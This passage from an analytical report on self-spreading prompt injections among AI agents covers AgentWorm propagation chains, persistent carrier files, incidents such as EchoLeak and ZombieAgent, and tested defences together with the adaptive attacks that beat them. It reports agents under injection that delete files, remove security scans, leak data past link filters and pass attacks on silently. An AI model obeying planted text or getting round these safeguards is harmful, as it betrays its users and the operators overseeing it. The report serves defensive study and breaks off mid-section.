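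Xu and colleagues conclude that planted instructions do not measurably fade, but their five rounds were close to repeats, with the same files, the same prompt and a model set to choose its most likely output. The *AgentWorm* restarts have a similar limitation. Neither experiment let the agent do weeks of other work and rewrite its files along the way. In *MemHarmBench*, where the agent did other work between sessions, its use of the planted rule declined somewhat.

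### Chains of up to five agents

Zhang and colleagues also let the attack pass from agent to agent, running 30 chains for each route. Every new victim started clean, and they stopped each chain after five hops. The last column shows the average that would result if every hop had the same chance of success p, which is p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵.

| Route | Average hops | Success per hop | Average expected at a constant rate |
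|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 | 86% | 3.3 |
| Add-on package | 4.8 | 96% | 4.4 |
| Chat message | 3.0 | 74% | 2.2 |

The cap matters most for packages, whose average is almost at the maximum of five hops. At a constant 96% success rate per hop, an uncapped chain would average 0.96 / 0.04 = 24 hops. This figure is unreliable as a prediction because all three measured averages are higher than a constant rate would produce. They would fit better if early hops nearly always succeeded and most failures came towards the end, in which case longer chains would do worse than the per-hop rates imply. The tests appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the easiest of the models to infect, because it was the default and the paper doesn't name another model for them.

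Zhang and colleagues say the chains were shorter by chat message because each agent has to write out the attack again. Over several hops, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague, and the exact changes to make became vague. The wording did not degrade this way when the attack spread by web page or package, where every victim reads the same stored file and the infected agent only has to direct others to it.

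This agrees with the experiments on shared documents, where the longest chains relied on an outside service to restore the text at every hop. Exact copying also helps defenders if every victim has to fetch the same page or package, because removing that source stops new infections by that route. There is no common source to remove when agents pass the text to one another.

### The same attack on Hermes Agent

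To find out whether the problem was specific to OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues adapted the package attack to Hermes Agent, an assistant that Nous Research developed independently. The attack succeeded in 34 of 60 trials (57%) with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the package route on OpenClaw.

Two differences help explain the lower rate on Hermes. It scans packages for dangerous patterns when the user installs them, and it loads a package's full instructions only when the agent decides it needs them. The scanner blocked the original attack every time but never caught the adapted version. The instruction for spreading was in plain language and contained nothing the scanner looked for. In 13 of the 47 trials where the attack spread, it did not run its command, so Hermes produced silent spreaders at about the same rate as Kimi on OpenClaw.

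The experimenters didn't test attacks through web pages on Hermes because it blocks addresses on the local machine or a private network, and in an isolated testbed the attacker's page must be at such an address. This rule wouldn't block a page on the public internet, so it doesn't show that Hermes is safe from web attacks.

Xu and colleagues also tried their memory attacks on Hermes, where the effect was weaker but did not disappear. Scheduled attacks might also be possible there, since Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes recurring prompts that the software sends to the agent as ordinary user messages.

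### Finding the files that bring text back

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) built a program that automatically finds files like AGENTS.md. It traces data through an agent framework's source code, from each point where the software reads a file to the points where it assembles the model's input. A file can help an attack spread if the agent can write to it and its contents later return to the model.

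The program found 31 such carriers in three open-source frameworks. The frameworks put the contents of 5 into the system prompt and the contents of the other 26 into the user prompt, which normally holds the user's requests. Zha and Wang report that agents obeyed planted text more often when it came through the user prompt, but they describe compliance only as "high" for the user prompt and "lower" for the system prompt. They suggest that models treat user messages as direct commands and give more weight to text near the end of the input.

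Another possible reason is that scheduled-task files are among the main carriers in the user prompt, and the software may explicitly tell the agent to carry out what they contain, as OpenClaw did with HEARTBEAT.md. Carriers in the system prompt can also succeed often, even if their success rate is lower. OpenClaw puts AGENTS.md in the system prompt, and infected agents in the *AgentWorm* tests still ran the planted command on most restarts.

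Zha and Wang then sent one message from a test account and let the attack spread through scheduled wake-ups and shared channels. It infected a chain of three agents in each framework and another chain of three that crossed from one framework to another. In another test, an infected agent that could only handle files and messages got a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's actions.

These results show that such spread is possible, but a rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The paper also warns that frequent wake-ups could let an attack reach every connected agent within minutes, but its speed results are given in hops, with no times. It reports that text tuned to survive summarising kept more of its ability to spread, but not how much more. If this finding holds up, the decay in the *AgentWorm* chat chains may be easier for an attacker to overcome than it looks.

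The model comparison covers only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which complied every time. Zha and Wang take this as a sign that the weakness lies mainly in the software's design. Results from two old, compliant models are weak evidence for that, especially since attack success on unmodified OpenClaw ranged from 40 to 84% depending on the model. Zha and Wang are withholding the frameworks' names and versions, the affected files and the attack text while the developers work on fixes. This protects users, but for now outsiders can't check the 31 carriers or repeat the tests.

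### Whether reading is more dangerous than writing

Zha and Wang argue that reading is the more dangerous operation for an agent. Traditional computer security treats writing as the main threat to a system's integrity, because reading a file changes nothing. A language model, however, may change what it does next because of what it has just read. They describe the attack as a sequence:

tainted write → later read into the model's context → high-risk action

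They base a defence on this order of events, with a proof that it breaks the sequence under stated assumptions.

Their own test of permissions shows that writing is as necessary to persistence as reading is. When they stopped an agent from writing files, the attack could still spread through messages but could not persist. Blocking messages instead stopped the spread but let the attack persist. Preventing both took both restrictions, which left the agent able to do little useful work. Their stronger point is that permission to read outside text can't count as harmless when the same agent is also allowed to act.

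### Contacts and people that the testbeds leave out

In the *AgentWorm* tests, the relay delivered every message and the receiving agent processed it immediately. Real group chats are less open because OpenClaw, by default, ignores groups not on an approved list. In an approved group, it replies only to messages that mention it, but it keeps other messages as background, so they may still reach the model later. Its ordinary group replies are also private unless the agent posts them with a separate tool. An infected agent that added the attack to a private reply would pass the propagation test without exposing anyone in the group.

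Defaults also limit spread through scheduled tasks. In April 2026, OpenClaw sent the output of a wake-up to an outside channel only if the owner chose one. By November, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, scheduled jobs had replaced HEARTBEAT.md, which the software no longer read. The standard job reports to the owner in a private message. This change removed one carrier, but others of the same kind remain because each job can keep notes that the agent edits and reads again on the next run.

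None of these experiments measured how many other agents a real assistant comes into contact with, so the contact rate in the projection for 40,000 agents is an assumption.

The testbeds also had nobody to interrupt the exchange, which could run to 24 turns. People can stop an attack, but they can also help it succeed, for instance by telling a hesitant agent to go ahead with what looks like routine set-up. How often they would do either is unknown.

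## Reports from deployed systems

Simulations and testbeds can't show how often injected instructions spread among the agents people use. The best evidence would be reports of attacks on real victims, confirmed by someone who had seen the logs, but few such reports are public. More often, security researchers attack a live product to show that an attack is possible, and the company then fixes the flaw. Other researchers count malicious posts or check how operators configure their agents, which gives some idea of how exposed agents are but not of how many have been infected.

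### Thirty-six attacks, coded by stage

Schneier and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They divide an attack into seven stages, modelled on a scheme for conventional computer intrusions. These seven stages describe what the attacker achieves, whereas Wang's four track how far the text travels. The last column is a tally from Schneier's table of cases.

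| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its training or its instructions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which files and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives to be read again | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
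| Lateral movement | The attack reaches another agent, application or user | 11 |
| Action on objective | The agent does what the attacker wanted, such as leaking data | 36 |

The record for each case describes how the attack carried out each stage, with a blank where a stage didn't occur. In a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, the planted text arrived in a calendar invitation (initial access) and got the model to act as if it had a different job (privilege escalation). The text stayed in the calendar, where the assistant could read it again whenever the user asked about meetings (persistence). The assistant then opened Zoom (lateral movement) and streamed video of the user (action on objective). This attack had five stages, the most in any of the 36 cases.

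The abstract says that at least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages, and the introduction says at least 15. The case table shows 22 such attacks, of which 15 date from 2025 or 2026, so the introduction's figure may cover only those. The total of 22 also depends on generous coding. For three attacks on Microsoft and Google assistants, the privilege escalation entry describes only something the software did automatically, such as mixing retrieved text into the prompt. Without those entries, the total would be 19.

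Schneier and colleagues write that attacks have steadily covered more stages. The average number of stages was 2.7 in 2023, 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in the last period. Most of the rise came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three cases. They also selected prominent cases, and elaborate attacks are more likely to become prominent.

An attack can have a high stage count without spreading between agents. In four of the 11 cases of lateral movement, one agent used its own permissions to reach another application or service, as with Zoom. In another four, the attack copied itself between agents or through shared code. Two of those, Morris II and Prompt Infection, ran in researchers' simulations. A third, AgentHopper, was a December 2025 demonstration in which an injection passed between coding assistants through code repositories. The review lists its outcome as "Exponential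 spread" but gives no number of infected agents or repositories.

### Demonstrations and victims

Almost all of the 36 cases are demonstrations. The clearest loss came in November 2024, when someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. But Freysa was a public game, and the winning message was the 482nd attempt across all players. The winner typed it directly to the agent rather than planting it in text for an unsuspecting user's agent to read.

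Other losses are harder to classify. For an attack on ChatGPT's search tool, the case table lists only manipulated output, but a note in the references mentions a documented cryptocurrency theft. The review also cites the theft of about 55 ether from a trading bot, aixbt, as an example of financial harm from promptware. But according to the headline of one news article it cites, the hacker had gained access to the bot's dashboard, which is different from planting text in something the bot reads.

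In March, the news briefing *The Thinking Machine Arrives* (2026) reported in a headline that a prompt injection "hits 4,000 developers". If that is right, the attack reached far more people than any demonstration. But the headline alone doesn't show whether those developers lost data or ran the attacker's code, or whether the injection passed from one agent to another.

### EchoLeak, 2025

Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. The attack began with an ordinary email from outside the organisation. Microsoft had classifiers to catch prompt injections, but Willison, the programmer who coined that term, explains that the email got past them because its instructions seemed to be addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

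The email could then stay in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it as background for one of the user's questions. Copilot followed the email's instructions, collected information from outside the email and put it into a web address in its reply. Microsoft's software blocked links and images that pointed to unapproved sites, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them. A request to the address in Copilot's reply delivered the information to the attacker.

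The attack reached one user's assistant and the data that the assistant could retrieve. It did not copy itself, and Schneier and colleagues record no lateral movement. Matsuoka reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score, which rates potential harm, of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack that worked on a commercial product. Its subtitle calls the attack the first "real-world" one of its kind, but the only known data theft took place in a controlled demonstration.

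### ZombieAgent, 2026

In January 2026, the security company Radware reported an attack on ChatGPT that it called ZombieAgent. It is the only case from 2026 that Schneier and colleagues classify as self-replicating. The planted text arrived in an email or file, and ChatGPT saved it to long-term memory. The software loads this memory into every conversation, so the model will read the text again. Schneier and colleagues say that this kind of storage therefore guarantees that the attack will reactivate, but *Hidden in Memory* showed that a model may not act on the stored text it reads.

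The attack also got ChatGPT to send out the user's data. The news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that the data left one character at a time, through web addresses the attacker had prepared. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from opening links from an email unless they are in a well-known public index or the user has supplied them in the chat.

OpenAI's fix supports Radware's account of the data theft, but it is weaker evidence about spread because it concerns outgoing links, not the copying of the attack. Blocking the links would not by itself remove an instruction that ChatGPT had already saved. The review's category for self-replication doesn't distinguish a copy that reaches another person's inbox from one that another person's assistant obeys. Only the second would count as an infection in the experiments on shared documents.

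*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) reports a later demonstration on agents connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. A security researcher got an injection into one component, which passed it on as a routine work request. The receiving agent may check such a request less strictly because it comes from a trusted source. Antipov names no victims. The article also describes two flaws in MCP software from Google and Rapid7, but these are conventional bugs that let an attacker redirect a server or tamper with a database query, so counting them as prompt injections would inflate the total.

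### What OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

OpenAI disclosed its self-copying email, file and Slack injections on September 25, 2026, in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Cross reports that OpenAI found them on June 27 and saw no effect outside simulations. The email and file attacks came from an automated attacker in the style of GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models.

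OpenAI had set out to find this copying. According to CBINEWS, it had also required each injection to make the model repeat the injection in a public channel. The attacker combined this requirement with other goals. In one test, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, a false note led an agent to remove a security scan from a software build script.

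CBINEWS describes the Slack attack as "multi-hop", but the hops are a series of messages that one agent reads. OpenAI's published examples show that fairly recent models can be made to reproduce an attack when another AI searches for a way to do it. As Cross points out, none of the examples shows a second agent picking up the copy and passing it on. They also don't provide a reproduction number.

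### Malicious posts on Moltbook

On Moltbook, the social network for agents, outsiders can see injections in circulation without access to anyone's private logs. Riegler and Gautam (2026) counted 506 posts containing injections in 72 hours. To get from posts to infections, one would also need to know how many agents read each post and how many of those obeyed it:

infections = posts × readers per post × share of readers that comply

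The same 506 posts would cause about one infection if two agents read each post and 0.1% of readers complied, but about 200 if 20 agents read each post and 2% complied. The count could also include many copies by one author, or posts that quote an attack to warn others about it.

Even 200 infections wouldn't show that the attack was spreading by itself, because all of them could come directly from the original posts, as they did in the *Mind Viruses* copy of the site. To detect further spread on the real site, researchers would have to link an agent's malicious post to one the agent had read earlier. Matching text wouldn't be enough to establish that link, because two agents might both have copied it from a third source.

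### How operators configure OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues, who infected OpenClaw agents on a private network in their AgentWorm trials, also looked at how people set up the software. On April 27, 2026, they collected the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub. They found 104 files in 88 repositories and kept 82 after removing duplicates and files they couldn't read. The table shows how many of those 82 had each protection.

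| Type of file | Files | Limits on commands | Sandbox | Login to reach the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of users' settings | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All usable files, including templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Of the 36 users who backed up their settings, 29 required a login. A login controls who can give the agent orders, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction, which arrives in something the agent reads while its owner is logged in. A sandbox would be more relevant, because it can keep an agent from making lasting changes to its own configuration file.

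Fourteen active deployments are a tiny sample of the roughly 40,000 OpenClaw agents then running. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no sandbox would be compatible with up to 23% of all deployments using one. This sample was not random, and operators who publish their settings may be less careful than those who keep them private. Some operators may also isolate the agent in ways this file might not mention, such as a separate virtual machine.

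Zhang and colleagues also scanned 393 community templates for the character file, SOUL.md. They found no security instructions in 216 of them (55%), and none that told the agent to protect its configuration files from other agents' instructions. Elsewhere, they say that fewer than five templates had such protection, which suggests that a few did.

Operators may leave protections off partly because they are inconvenient. Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One operator had spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before downgrading the software. The survey is good evidence that many agents were open to an attack like AgentWorm, but Zhang and colleagues did not check whether anyone had attacked them. Searching public AGENTS.md files for known attack text would come closer to measuring infections, though it would miss reworded copies.

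### Why nobody can calculate an infection rate

An infection rate is the number of agents infected over some period, divided by the number that could have been infected. Public sources don't give that total. The figure of 40,000 covers one product and includes agents that may never read anything from a stranger. A rate per poisoned document would be more informative, but nobody has published how many poisoned documents real agents read.

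The number of infections is also unknown, because people choose which cases to report. Researchers publish attacks that work and seldom list those that fail, so published cases exaggerate how often attempts succeed. Victims may have reasons to stay silent, so published cases probably also understate the number of attacks. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The number of disclosures also depends on where researchers look. In 2025, Noma Security showed that an attacker could steal customer records from Salesforce's Agentforce by planting text in a public sales form. Cross reports that Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in the same product in September 2026, again involving a poisoned sales form. Salesforce had fixed them by August 19. These disclosures show that the weakness returned, but not that Agentforce customers suffered more attacks than users of other products.

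Some attacks leave no trace where a victim would look. ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, used hidden text in an email to make the tool search the user's inbox and send data to the attacker. Matsuoka explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the employer's security software. In other demonstrations, the injection only got the agent to install conventional malware, which then carried out the rest of the attack. An investigator might find the malware and never learn that the agent had installed it because of a planted instruction.

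The companies that run these assistants have more of the necessary data. If one of them checked a random sample of n sessions in which an agent had read outside content, and found none in which the agent obeyed an injection, the true rate would be below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a million sessions, that is three per million, provided the check would recognise an injection that the agent had reworded. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers, and OpenAI said it had seen no real incidents, but neither gave a figure for n, so their statements can't be turned into an upper limit.

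## Defences tested by experiment

A defence can block an attack's harmful action and still leave the planted text in memory, where another agent may read it. It can also clear the memory only after the agent has passed the text on. The meaning of a good result therefore depends on whether the researchers checked for the harmful action, the spread of the text or what remained afterwards.

### Training models to resist what they read

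The earliest place to stop an injected instruction is in the model that reads it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how it trained an automated attacker of the same name. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made another model fail, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could change, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

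GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the indirect-injection scenarios tested, none of which it had trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but spread depends on indirect ones. The closest figure for indirect injections is a score above 97% on several benchmarks of browsing and developer tools, so the failure rate could be up to 3%.

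The 0.05% is also an average per attempt. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 39% of the time:

1 − 0.9995^1000 = 0.39

OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests, but gives no figures for either.

Tests by other researchers suggest the protection is partial. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted nearly all of the standard attacks used by Gong and colleagues but accepted about a third of those with instructions close to the user's task. A model can also decline to follow an instruction but still quote it in a summary.

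### Rerunning a step with weaker text

AttriGuard, a defence from He and colleagues, checks each tool call before the agent makes it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and after reading the page the agent proposes to message a stranger. AttriGuard gives the agent's model a copy of the history with the same past actions, but with the outside text rewritten by another model to be less commanding. If the agent still proposes the message, the user's task probably justifies it. If it doesn't, the web page was probably the cause, and AttriGuard blocks the call.

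The rewriting has up to three steps. The first turns anything that looks like computer code or a tool call into plain sentences. The second turns instructions into descriptions of what the text says, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." The third weakens claims that an action is necessary. A call passes automatically only if the second run proposes the same tool with the same arguments. Two runs of a model rarely match word for word, so if the tool matches but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call fits the user's task.

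Four standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 17% of the time on average against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% against Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, none succeeded, but each task took about three times as long. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 60 to 54% with Llama but rose from 58 to 67% with Gemini. With only 92 tasks, chance may explain much of either change. The clearest loss was in Llama's travel tasks, where completion fell by roughly 20%. These tasks needed up to 18 tool calls, which gave the two runs that AttriGuard compares more chances to differ for harmless reasons.

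Running the agent on the rewritten text alone would be simpler, but the rewriting loses details. With GPT-4.1-mini, that version also blocked every attack but completed 62% of ordinary tasks, compared with AttriGuard's 71%.

In this test, "stopped" means the agent made no harmful tool call. AttriGuard doesn't check the text of the agent's replies, and He and colleagues exclude attacks that affect only what an agent writes. An agent could therefore count as protected even if its reply carried a planted line to the next agent.

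### Screening what an agent saves

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tests a defence that checks an assistant's memory, which the paper's attack needs in order to spread. An off-the-shelf classifier called Jev reads the assistant's list of memories and returns the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The experimenters first asked whether the list showed signs of prompt injection. Jev flagged all 104 infected lists, scoring each at 0.98 or more, and none of the 104 ordinary lists, which scored 0.04 or less.

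The ordinary lists contained only facts and preferences. When the experimenters added harmless instructions to 24 of them, such as a user's request to confirm the total before every order, Jev flagged all 24. They then changed the question to ask whether any instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. False alarms fell to 4 of 24, and Jev still caught all 104 infected lists. The remaining false alarms came from routine data-handling instructions, such as a reminder to archive chat logs every week.

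Wang's keyword filter blocked planted text in PDFs but not in web pages, perhaps because it depended on particular words. Jev was less sensitive to wording. Using the first question, it flagged all 12 infected lists in which a language model had paraphrased the instructions. But it detected a false belief with no instruction attached in only one of five cases.

The check could therefore prevent full infection while leaving the attacker's false belief in memory. The experimenters ran it on memories they had recorded, not in a live simulation, so it is unknown how much it would reduce spread. They also didn't test what an assistant should do after an alarm. Jev scores the list as a whole, so the software would still have to find the bad entry or reject the latest change.

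### A paragraph of warning

*Mind Viruses* reports the defence that took the least effort. The experimenters added a paragraph to the end of the agent's SOUL.md file, warning that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and telling the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. They wrote the paragraph with a language model in one attempt and did not refine it.

With the warning in place, agents stopped passing on the four texts that asked for an action. Some warned agents even persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its own file. In later tests with new texts, a warned agent occasionally carried out the requested action but refused to pass the text on.

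The study does not measure how much the warning disrupts normal work, which could be a lot in a team that relies on agents to relay instructions. A coordinator might reasonably ask an agent to run the tests before saving its code and to tell the next agent to do the same. Taken literally, the warning would forbid this. In one exchange, a warned agent apologised in case the message it had refused was a genuine systems test.

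### Cures and self-diagnosis

A defender who controls only a few agents can't install a warning in all of them. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the protection spread from agent to agent, as the attack does. They used the image attack from *Agent Smith*, in which an altered picture spreads because the agents' search software keeps ranking it first.

A few defended agents check their own conversations for harmful output. When a defended agent detects harmful output, it makes a "cure", a picture that ranks above the infectious one in the same searches but produces normal replies. Other agents then retrieve the cure and pass it on. The detector judged about 85% of outputs correctly on a single check. It can be fairly weak because the defended agents usually encounter the infectious picture many times.

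The defender controlled four of the 128 agents in the tests. The table gives the range of results across four versions of the attack and, where Cowpox was present, two ways of making the cure. All figures are percentages of agents.

| | Without Cowpox | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Infected in round 50 | 94–99 | 0–3 |
| Highest share infected in any round | 99–100 | 55–78 |
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100 | 84–92 |

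Cowpox ended the outbreak, but only after most agents had produced harmful output. If that output had included a stolen password, ending the outbreak would not have undone the leak. An agent can also stop behaving harmfully while the infectious picture is still in its album. If newer pictures push out the cure before the infectious picture, the agent becomes vulnerable again.

Cowpox had almost no effect on an uninfected group's performance on the general tasks Wu and colleagues used. After an outbreak, however, agents tended to keep choosing the same one or two cures, which made their conversations repetitive.

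Ma and colleagues object that a cure of this kind replaces one dominant picture with another. In their defence, each agent looks for infection in itself before it talks to anyone. It simulates several future conversations while playing different characters. A healthy agent should choose different pictures for different characters, while an infected one keeps returning to the same picture. Entropy measures this variety:

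E = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of simulated conversations in which the agent chose picture i. E is 3.3 bits if ten conversations use ten different pictures, and 0.5 bits if nine of the ten use the same picture. The method also compares the meaning of the replies and diagnoses an infection only if both measures fall below thresholds set from healthy agents.

The treatment depends on when the infection seems to have begun. If the agent's behaviour has just changed sharply, the software restores an earlier version of the album. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half and keeps dividing the suspicious part until it finds the infectious picture. If one picture in ten is infectious, this takes at most four rounds.

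The highest share of agents ever infected fell from over 95% to below 5.47%, and the variety of conversation stayed close to that of healthy agents. The claim that the spread was stopped is stronger here than with Cowpox, because the software deletes the picture before most agents encounter it. But the comparison is unequal, because the diagnosis runs in every agent and needs extra model calls for the simulated conversations, while Cowpox needed access to only 3% of agents. We can't infer much from either result about text passed on in an agent's own words, which has no fixed picture to outrank or delete.

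### Advice, command limits and sandboxes

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of protection against the AgentWorm attacks on OpenClaw, using four models and 180 trials per setting. They took the written advice from files published by OpenClaw users. General caution, such as telling the agent to ask before acting externally, lowered the share of fully successful attacks from 65% to 55%. Adding that outside content is data and never instructions brought it to 53%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A further rule against changing configuration files at the request of a message, web page or package lowered it to 37%, though attacks through packages still succeeded half the time.

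According to Zhang and colleagues, models often read the rule and the planted text in the same file and gave them equal authority. This may explain why an infected agent obeys the text, but not why a clean agent wrote it into the file.

The advice was much less effective than the warning in *Mind Viruses*, though it isn't clear why. The warning specifically described self-spreading requests, but the studies also used different models, and the AgentWorm trials allowed repeated attempts and delivery through packages and web pages.

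OpenClaw's own controls work outside the model. The next table shows how two of them affected each part of the attack, as percentages of trials.

| Outcome | No added control | Limits on commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the attack | 79 | 75 | 0 |
| Agent ran the harmful command | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent passed the attack on | 76 | 70 | 0 |
| All three | 65 | 0 | 0 |

Both controls reduce full attacks to zero, but command limits stop only the harmful command. The attack can still be saved because OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool that these limits don't cover. The limits may also not block every harmful command in other versions. Zhang and colleagues write that the command to fetch further orders works even with the shell (the tool for running commands) disabled, but in this test it went through the shell and the limits blocked it.

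The sandbox puts the agent's tools in a temporary container. If the agent adds the attack to its configuration file, only the copy in the container changes, and the software discards that copy when the session ends, so the attack leaves no lasting trace on the host machine. But the experimenters checked for the harmful command only after a restart, when the planted text was already gone. During the first session, the agent might still run a command inside the container or forward the text.

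Zhang and colleagues did not measure the sandbox's effect on normal work. As they describe it, the sandbox would also discard changes the user wanted to keep, including useful memories. An operator could exempt the memory file, but that would reopen the route the shared-document attack uses.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence may do well in a test only because the attack was written before the defence existed. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Hermes Agent's package scanner also failed after Zhang and colleagues rewrote the AgentWorm attack to avoid it.

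He et al. adapted the Nasr method to test AttriGuard and several rivals. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. It had a description of the defence, saw which tool calls the defence blocked, and used this information to revise the planted text. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted | Llama 3.3 70B, standard | Llama 3.3 70B, adapted |
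|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspected instructions | 0 | 30 | 0 | 41 |
| PIGuard, a detector | 5 | 52 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON, a detector | 0 | 82 | – | – |
| Meta-SecAlign, a specially trained model | – | – | 2 | 25 |

On Gemini, the standard attack never succeeded against three defences, but the adapted attack beat them in 7 to 82% of cases, a difference the standard test did not reveal. AttriGuard's 7% is four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 16%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase it. This is good evidence that AttriGuard is harder to beat than its rivals, although its own designers ran the attack, and an outside team might find a stronger one.

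*Mind Viruses* also tested the warning paragraph against an attacker that could adapt, by rerunning its search for spreading texts on agents that had the warning. The model writing the texts could read the full conversations. None of more than 150 texts got past the first hop, and the best one infected its first target about 5% of the time. The same kind of search had found texts that spread well without the warning, so its failure here is some evidence that the warning works. But the test covered only Claude Haiku 4.5 and used no established techniques for overriding a system prompt, which the study says might work.

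To test Cowpox, Wu and colleagues let the attacker alter a cure until it outranked the original. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. They argue that the defender has the easier job, because a cure only has to rank highly, while an infectious picture must also cause harm. The test covered only one new attack and Cowpox's response to it.

GPT-Red is an adaptive attacker because it revises its attacks based on how a model responds. However, its training ended before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks, so the 0.05% failure rate was measured against an attacker that had not been retrained to beat GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers and says that scaling up this training has already revealed new threats to existing models.

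The memory classifier was not tested against an attacker who searches for wording that would pass it. Zhang and colleagues tested advice and OpenClaw's controls with fixed attack templates. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how agents search their albums, but they do not describe the attacker as knowing about the diagnosis, so their headline figure is not evidence about an adaptive attack. An attacker could try to avoid detection by making the picture appear less often, but the picture would then spread more slowly.

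Rewording an attack is less of a problem for the sandbox, because it doesn't change which files the software discards. To make the text persist, an attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the container or store the text elsewhere, such as in a shared document.

### Whether imperfect defences still help

Defenders reply that a beatable defence can still be useful. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that more resistant models make an attack more expensive to find. But even its long search against GPT-5.6 Luna cost only about $200 in model calls, which would deter few serious attackers.

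The argument is stronger for spread than for a single theft. In AttriGuard's adaptive test, the attacker knew each user's task and could write a different text for each case, but a self-spreading text has to work on many agents whose tasks and defences the attacker can't see. The attacker can still practise on a copy. GPT-Red refined its attack in a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office before using it on the real system, where the attack cut prices and cancelled another customer's order.

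Stopping an outbreak also doesn't require stopping every infection. To bring a reproduction number R below one, a defence has to prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/R

In the large simulations from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, early values of R were 1.3 to 2.1, so a defence would have to prevent 23 to 52% of transmissions to stop the spread. A defence that failed a third of the time would be enough across that range, provided the attacker did not adjust the attack. If agents had ten times as many contacts and R rose to 21, the defence would have to prevent more than 95% of transmissions.

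Zhang and colleagues and OpenAI both recommend using several defences together. If two defences each let through 30% of attacks and fail independently, only 9% get past both. If the same attacks beat both, 30% still get through. But in Wang's tests, three defences together stopped none of the instructions planted in web text.

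## Designs that limit spread by construction

The three defences that failed together in Wang's tests all depended on recognising a bad instruction or discouraging a model from following it. Other designs assume the model will sometimes follow such an instruction, and use ordinary software to restrict what can happen next. A simple example is the sandbox that kept AgentWorm out of an agent's configuration. More elaborate designs control which text can influence which action.

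### Writing the plan before reading the page

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The planning model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and stores each result in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.

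Suppose a single CaMeL agent handles the entire running example. Its program fetches the page, has the quarantined model summarise it, and emails the summary to the supervisor. The planner finishes writing this program before the planted line arrives, so the line can corrupt the summary but can't add a second email.

An attacker can change the values that pass through a fixed plan. If the program takes the recipient's address from a page the attacker controls, the attacker chooses the recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with static checks, explains that CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's policies, which might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it.

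CaMeL's limits on spread depend on its interpreter, which runs a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises this choice because features such as exceptions and dynamic typing make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. It recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

### When one protected agent instructs another

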